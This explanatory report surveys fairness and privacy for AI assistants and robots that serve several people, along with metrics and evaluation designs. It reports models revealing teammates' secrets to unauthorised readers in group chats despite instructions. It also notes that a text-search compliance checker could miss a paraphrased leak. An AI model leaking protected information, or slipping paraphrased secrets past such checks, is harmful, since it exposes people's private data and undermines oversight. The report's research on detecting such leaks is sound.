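Even an assistant with only one principal can leak more private information when it replies to a group than when it replies to one person. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) placed such assistants in 562 simulated workplace chats, where each spoke for one member of a team of 20. With five secrets and 20 readers, there are 100 combinations of secret and reader, and a reply is a leak if it reveals even one secret to a reader who should not have it. GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 26.7% of group chats, compared with 14.2% when the same conversation ended in a private reply to one colleague. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5%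 and 9.9%. In both settings, the assistants had instructions on who should not receive the information.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

If models can't keep permissions straight, ordinary software can do part of the job. *Harness-MU* wraps a language model in four components:

1. The Gatekeeper looks up what each user may see before the model writes anything.
2. The Mediator, which uses the language model, plans whether to grant or refuse each request and whose goals take priority.
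3. A separate Worker writes each user's reply. It sees that user's request and the shared information, but not the other users' conversations.
4. The ComplianceChecker searches each finished reply for protected text that its reader may not see, and replaces the whole reply with a refusal if it finds any.

The system's designers tested it on Muses-Bench tasks with four models, and no protected text reached an unauthorised user. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of authorised users who got what they asked for rose from 59.7% to 98.9%. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, that share rose from 25.7% to 58.9%, and accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 31% to 78%.

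The perfect privacy score is weak evidence for Harness-MU's design. Before the final check, DeepSeek's privacy score was 93.2%, hardly better than the 92.6% it achieved without Harness-MU. The final check raised the score to 100% by searching for protected text, and the test measures leaks with the same kind of search. Both could miss a reply that gave someone's salary as "a little under six figures". The improvement in service is better evidence for the design, because the final check contributed nothing to it. Each Worker gets a clear instruction to grant or refuse, and a Worker that answers an authorised user never reads messages from anyone else who is trying to persuade the system to give them access.

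Separate Workers use more tokens in total, but they run in parallel, so DeepSeek finished 11% sooner than it did in the ordinary set-up. The arrangement suits private conversations, like those of the airline's callers, better than a group chat, where everybody reads the same reply and the agent has to write for the person with the fewest permissions. The Gatekeeper also needs a list of permissions to enforce, which most households don't have.

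### Knowing when to speak

An assistant in a group takes up everyone's attention each time it speaks. A comment about hotel prices distracts the group if it comes before they discuss hotels, and is useless after they have booked one.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked the people in the conversation when they would have wanted such a comment. In groups of two to four, 89 participants held 35 typed conversations, planning trips or discussing research. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. Each participant then marked the best point for a message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it shouldn't appear at all.

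For 77% of the messages, there was at least one moment that everyone in the group found acceptable, but they all chose the same best moment for only 30%.

The researchers then gave 15 models the same messages and let them decide when to send each one. When the models could see the whole conversation, they chose the best point for at least one person 57.8% of the time. When they saw it one turn at a time, as a real assistant would, this fell to 19.0%. They sent the message before anyone would have welcomed it in 46.4% of cases and too late for everyone in only 1.0%. Letting them see five turns ahead raised the share of best points to only 22.4%.

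Outsiders to the conversation who did the same task turn by turn were somewhat better than the average model. They chose somebody's best point to come in 23.7% of the time and came in too early 39.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, outperformed these outsiders, choosing somebody's best point 32.8% of the time.

The models may rush because they rarely consider waiting. In their written reasoning, they justified speaking by the message's relevance in 92.8% of cases and explicitly considered waiting in only 0.14%. Asking a model to compare speaking now with speaking later might help, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. Developers can also train models on *When2Speak* (2026), a collection of artificial group conversations with decisions to speak or stay silent.

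An assistant could instead wait until someone calls on it. That avoids most interruptions but gives more help to people who are comfortable asking. If Chloe never mentions ChatGPT by name in the household's chat, its conversations may mostly be about what Ana and Ben want.

### Assertive and quiet members

Yang and colleagues warn that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly suggests that models might over-represent a group's dominant opinions. Neither work tests this, so the evidence is indirect.

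In a variation on Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues usually gave the highest authority to an intern or another junior employee, and told the models that authority came from being in charge of the task rather than from job titles. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it still partly deferred to impressive titles.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) measured how fully and accurately AI summaries of debates covered each speaker. All the models except GPT-5 favoured people who spoke early or late over those in the middle. Instructing the models to give every speaker equal attention made no significant difference. An assistant that summarises a long house meeting could cover Chloe's points less well because she spoke halfway through. It might do better to summarise each person's points separately before combining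 them, and to ask each person whether it has missed anything.

An assistant can also try to draw quiet people out. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that an AI facilitator got the least active members to contribute more and made it more likely that everyone shared what they knew, but the groups' final decisions were no better. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities. The total number of messages rose only because the AI facilitator wrote so many itself.

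## How should an allocation policy be evaluated?

Suppose the company that makes Ana, Ben and Chloe's robot is choosing between several allocation policies. It could measure the total benefit, for example by the average time to finish a request, and how evenly people share in it. It could check whether the robot respects seniority and puts urgent needs first, and how much people gain by exaggerating. It could also ask residents whether they find the robot fair and understand its decisions well enough to challenge them. A policy that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

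### Jain's index

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed a single number for how evenly a system treats its users. If *n* people receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, Jain's index is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)).

The index is 1 when everyone gets the same amount and 1/*n* when one of *n* people gets everything. If 10 of 100 people get $2 each and the rest get nothing, the index is 20² / (100 × 40) = 0.1, which is also the fraction of people who got something. The unit doesn't matter, so minutes and hours give the same score.

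Jain and colleagues deliberately left open what *x* should be. It could be response time or the share of each person's demand that the system meets. When people have unequal entitlements, *x* can be each person's allocation divided by their entitlement.

The choice of *x* can reverse the ranking of two policies. If *x* is slowdown (finishing time divided by job length), first come, first served gives Ana, Ben and Chloe slowdowns of 1, 7 and 4.5. The index is then 12.5² / (3 × 70.25) = 0.74, against 0.97 for shortest first and 0.93 for equal sharing. If *x* is finishing time, first come, first served rises to 0.97, while shortest first falls to 0.62. Slowdown is the better choice here, since few people would expect a five-minute job to take as long as a thirty-minute one.

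The index also doesn't measure how well people do overall. If the robot sat idle for an hour before starting, the index of finishing times under shortest first would rise from 0.62 to 0.96, even though everyone would finish an hour later. The index can also be high when someone is neglected. If 19 people in an office get equal help and one gets none, it is 0.95.

*A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) objects that when *x* is the share of demand met, the index favours proportional division even where that doesn't suit the problem. Suppose the robot has 30 minutes, Ana wants 50 and Ben wants 10. Proportional division gives Ana 25 and Ben 5, and scores 1. Giving Ben all 10 and Ana the other 20 scores 0.84. If Ana claimed to need 110 minutes, proportional division would give her 27.5 and Ben 2.5, and the index would still be 1 because it uses the demand she claimed.

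### Envy-freeness

A division is envy-free if everyone values their own share at least as much as anybody else's. Each person judges all the shares by their own standards, so the test doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026) note in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* that an envy-free division is sometimes impossible, because two people may want the same indivisible item.

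With the robot, a person's share could be the particular minutes they get. Under first come, first served, Ben and Chloe would both rather have Ana's half hour at the start. Under shortest first, nobody would swap. Ana wouldn't trade her 30 minutes for Ben's five, because she couldn't finish her job in five minutes. Equal sharing is envy-free too. But if people compare places in line instead, Ana envies Ben under shortest first, because she would like to go first with her own job, and every other order also leaves somebody envious.

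Compensation can remove this envy. *No-envy in Queueing Problems* (Chun, 2004) considers people whose jobs are equally long but whose waiting costs differ. The most efficient order serves those with the highest waiting costs first. Nobody envies anyone if, for each pair of neighbours in line, the later person receives more than the earlier one by at least the later person's cost of waiting one turn and at most the earlier person's. For example, if those costs are 6, 4 and 2 credits, the first person could pay 4 credits, the second receive 1 and the third receive 3.

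Chun also proves that, with three or more people, no efficient and envy-free rule can ensure that a rise in one person's waiting cost never helps any of the others, and none can ensure that it never hurts any of them.

People may also lie about their waiting costs. Kayı and Ramaekers (2010) identified the only rule with payments that is efficient, strategy-proof and treats equals equally, and this rule is also envy-free. *No-envy, solidarity, and strategy-proofness in the queueing problem* (Yengin and Chun, 2020) describes the whole family of rules that are both strategy-proof and envy-free. An evaluator can therefore look for a policy that prevents both exaggeration and envy, at least where people are willing to pay and receive credits.

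### Scoring the three orders

The table scores the three orders of service on several measures. RAQFM compares each person's service with an equal share of the robot.

| Measure | First come, first served | Shortest first | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean finishing time in minutes (lower is better) | 36.7 | 21.7 | 28.3 |
| Jain's index of slowdown (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
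| RAQFM variance (lower is better) | 204.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Times a later arrival finishes before an earlier one | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| People who would rather have someone else's minutes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most minutes anyone can gain by understating a job's length | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Shortest first does best on speed and slowdown, equal sharing on RAQFM, and first come, first served on seniority. The choice of measure therefore favors some residents over others. A resident who mostly makes short requests has reason to argue for slowdown as the measure, and one who plans ahead and asks early has reason to argue for seniority.

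The result in the last row depends on which lies the evaluator tests. Under shortest first, Ana could say that her job takes four minutes, go first, and finish at minute 30 instead of 45. Understating a job's length doesn't help under equal sharing, but Chloe could split her request in two and get two shares of the robot. She would then finish at minute 20 instead of 25, and Ben would finish five minutes later than he otherwise would.

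None of these measures accounts for need. If each minute of delay harms Ana ten times as much as it harms Ben or Chloe, total harm is 380 under first come, first served, 470 under shortest first and 490 under equal sharing. First come, first served does the least harm here only because Ana happened to ask first.

The company should therefore agree on the measures with the people who will use the robot before it sees any results. It can sometimes reject a policy without settling which measure matters most. In simulations for *Scheduling With Inexact Job Sizes* (2019), jobs of every size had a lower average slowdown under two other rules than under equal sharing.

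### Fairness over time

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning face a similar problem when they train an agent by trial and error to pursue several goals, each with its own reward, because each goal can stand for a person. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) want a fairness score to meet three conditions. It should rise when some people gain and nobody loses. It should also rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one without reversing which of them is better off. Finally, it should stay the same if people swap outcomes.

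The generalised Gini welfare function sorts people from worst-off to best-off, multiplies their gains by decreasing weights and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the horror film from film night, worth 10, 9 and 0 to the three residents, scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.7. The documentary scores 5 and the thriller 5.2. More equal weights bring the ranking closer to that of a plain sum, and putting nearly all the weight on the worst-off person brings it closer to that of maximin. The third condition wouldn't suit a household that had agreed to put a sick resident first.

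In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported both total reward and Jain's index. Their agent moved through a four-room grid with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. They trained it on 300 recorded random walks.

| Policy | Total reward | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained to maximise the total | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained to maximise Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

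Maximising Nash welfare made the rewards almost equal and reduced the total reward by only about 5%. Judged by Jain's index alone, wandering at random would look better than maximising the total, even though random wandering collected less than a third as much reward. The size of the trade-off between equality and total reward depends on where the goals are in the maze, so we can infer little from it about homes.

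Evaluators also have to decide whether to score each outcome and average the scores, or average each person's gains first and score those averages. Suppose a robot tosses a coin every evening to choose between a film worth 10 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and one worth the reverse. If the score gives a weight of 0.7 to whoever gains less and 0.3 to whoever gains more, each evening scores 3. Each person's average gain is 5, so scoring the averages gives 5. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for scoring the averages, which makes sense if the evenings balance out.

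However, their averages are expectations over everything that might happen, so a robot that tossed one coin on the day it arrived and favoured the winner from then on would also give Ana and Ben equal expectations and score 5. It would be better to add up what each person in a home actually got over several weeks, score that home, and then average the scores across homes.

Final totals can hide a long period of unfairness too. Goldberg and colleagues therefore propose recording the largest envy in the group after each allocation and adding up the results. In a simplified version of their example, a robot does ten small favours worth 1 each, one a day, followed by a big one worth 10. If Ana gets all the small favours and Ben the big one, they end up level, but Ben's envy after each favour adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If they take turns getting the small favours and Ana then gets the big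 one, the sum is only 15, although Ben ends up 10 behind.

If that gap stays at 10, the second sum also reaches 55 after four more days, so the ranking depends on when the test stops. The measure also gives the same score whether Ana and Ben take turns being behind or Ben is always behind. An evaluator should keep a separate running total for each person.

### Four ways to run an evaluation

Simulation is the cheapest design. Researchers can give several policies the same requests, try thousands of different weeks and raise the load as high as they like. They can also compare a policy with an ideal that no real system could reach. Wei and colleagues, for example, found that the fairness of their scheduler Equinox was within 17% of a version with perfect predictions. But simulated people do only what they are programmed to do, so a simulation won't show whether real residents would stop asking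 after being ignored for a week.

A benchmark with an answer key, such as Muses-Bench, gives every AI model the same cases and marks the answers right or wrong. It can show that a model breaks an agreed rule, but not whether the rule is good. Marking also needs care because an empty reply can satisfy an instruction to avoid certain words, so Yang and colleagues give empty replies no credit.

Controlled studies with people can show that a policy causes a reaction, because researchers randomly assign participants to policies. What the studies find also depends on the questions they use. Claure and colleagues, who found that fairness ratings changed during a game, asked whether the robot's support "towards me" was fair. Someone could agree with that and still think the other player had been badly treated, so it helps to ask about the treatment of both players. They also checked that players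 had noticed the unequal help, since a lack of complaints means little if nobody noticed. But their study, like the team Tetris study, used a short game, so it can't show how resentment grows between people who live together.

Field trials show how a system handles noise, habits and other people's plans, but they are usually small and short. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot that gave reminders stayed in each home for about four days, and two of the ten families couldn't take part because of their schedules. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families had a robot for six to eight days, and a researcher checked the logs every night and updated the robot's information by hand. A manufacturer couldn't give every customer that much attention. Trials this short can still show whether a family uses a robot at all.

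In a longer trial, Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026, *Faulty Coffees*) put a robot barista in a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England, for five weeks and offered residents a free coffee every day. They wanted to know whether telling stories would keep people coming back. The robot served 44 coffees to 32 people, 23 of whom came only once.

### People who drop out of the data

The robot barista's log of coffees served leaves out the people who failed to get one. One resident gave up because the robot couldn't hear them, and another took the cup away too early. Staff said many residents started an order and then left. Wilson and colleagues held exit interviews with only five participants and two staff. They recommend that future trials also seek out people who never finished an order.

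The average wait can even fall when a poorly served person gives up asking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each make ten requests in the first week, and Ana and Ben wait 5 minutes each time while Chloe waits 20. The average wait is 10 minutes. If Chloe makes only one request in the sixth week and nothing else changes, the average falls to 5.7 minutes, although the robot is no faster.

Scores also depend on who counts as a user. The numbers of coffees per customer in Stockton give a Jain's index of about 0.78. If eight more residents had tried to get coffee and failed, including them would lower the index to 0.62. Neither figure alone is much evidence about fairness, because some residents didn't drink much coffee. Residents also shared loyalty cards, so two people could look like one regular customer.

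An evaluation in a home is most likely to miss the people with the least say. The exit interviews for *Designing Robots for Families* had to include at least one parent and one main child, so a younger brother or a grandmother might never have been asked. Some people also stay away for reasons unrelated to the robot. One Stockton resident mentioned trying to avoid a neighbour who was always in the bistro.

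### Heavy load

A policy that works when there are few requests may fail when many people want something at once. Under equal sharing with random arrivals, a five-minute request takes 10 minutes on average when the robot is busy half the time, but 100 minutes when it is busy 95% of the time. Almost any policy will look good in a trial where the robot is mostly idle.

Averages are also less informative under load. *Improving Nonpreemptive Multiserver Job Scheduling with Quickswap* (2025) simulated jobs from Google's computing clusters. Two scheduling rules had low average response times but left the heaviest jobs waiting orders of magnitude longer than the lightest. The overall average did not show this gap because light jobs were so common.

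Load can change people's behaviour as well as their waiting times. The bistro in Stockton was so noisy at lunchtime that residents and the robot struggled to hear each other. Staff often had to repeat what the robot said, and some residents told staff it didn't matter and left. Staff also spent time helping people with the touchscreen, which a measure of the robot's speed would leave out.

### A test for a home or an office

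A test that exposes these problems could run for eight weeks in 30 homes. Each home would try one policy for four weeks and another for the next four, in random order:

1. Before the test, the researchers list everyone the robot affects, including children, regular guests and cleaners. The residents choose the measures and decide what would count as failure, such as one person waiting twice as long as the others for similar requests.
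2. The robot records who tried to get help, when, and whether they got it, including attempts that people abandoned. Twice a week, the researchers privately ask each person whether they wanted help but didn't ask for it, and why.
3. Once a week, the residents stage a rush of four requests within two minutes. One is a long job, one comes from a guest, one is urgent and comes from the quietest resident, and one is trivial but falsely marked urgent. They repeat the rush with people asking in a different order.
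4. Every fortnight, each person predicts whom the robot would serve first in a new situation and explains how they would challenge its choice. They also challenge one real decision, and the researchers record whether anything changes.
5. The researchers keep a running total of each person's waits, failed requests and lost disagreements, and report the worst-off person in each home as well as the average.

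The policy has failed Chloe if her requests fall from ten a week to one while she still tells the researchers about things she wanted done, even if the recorded waits are short. The drop is not a failure of the policy if it happens because she is away or has learned to do something herself.

Thirty homes might produce tens of thousands of requests, but the researchers must analyze the data by household because the sample is still only 30 households. Resentment from the first month may carry over into the second, so they should compare the first months separately. They can also replay the recorded requests in a simulation to see how other policies would have ordered them, although people might have made different requests under those policies.

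In an office, the same test could follow a shared assistant through a quiet week and a week with a major deadline. The staged requests should include an urgent one from a junior employee and a trivial one from a manager. Staff must be able to answer anonymously, because few people will tell their employer that the assistant always helps the boss first. In a small team, even an anonymous answer may reveal who wrote it, so someone outside the company should collect the answers and report only combined results from several teams.
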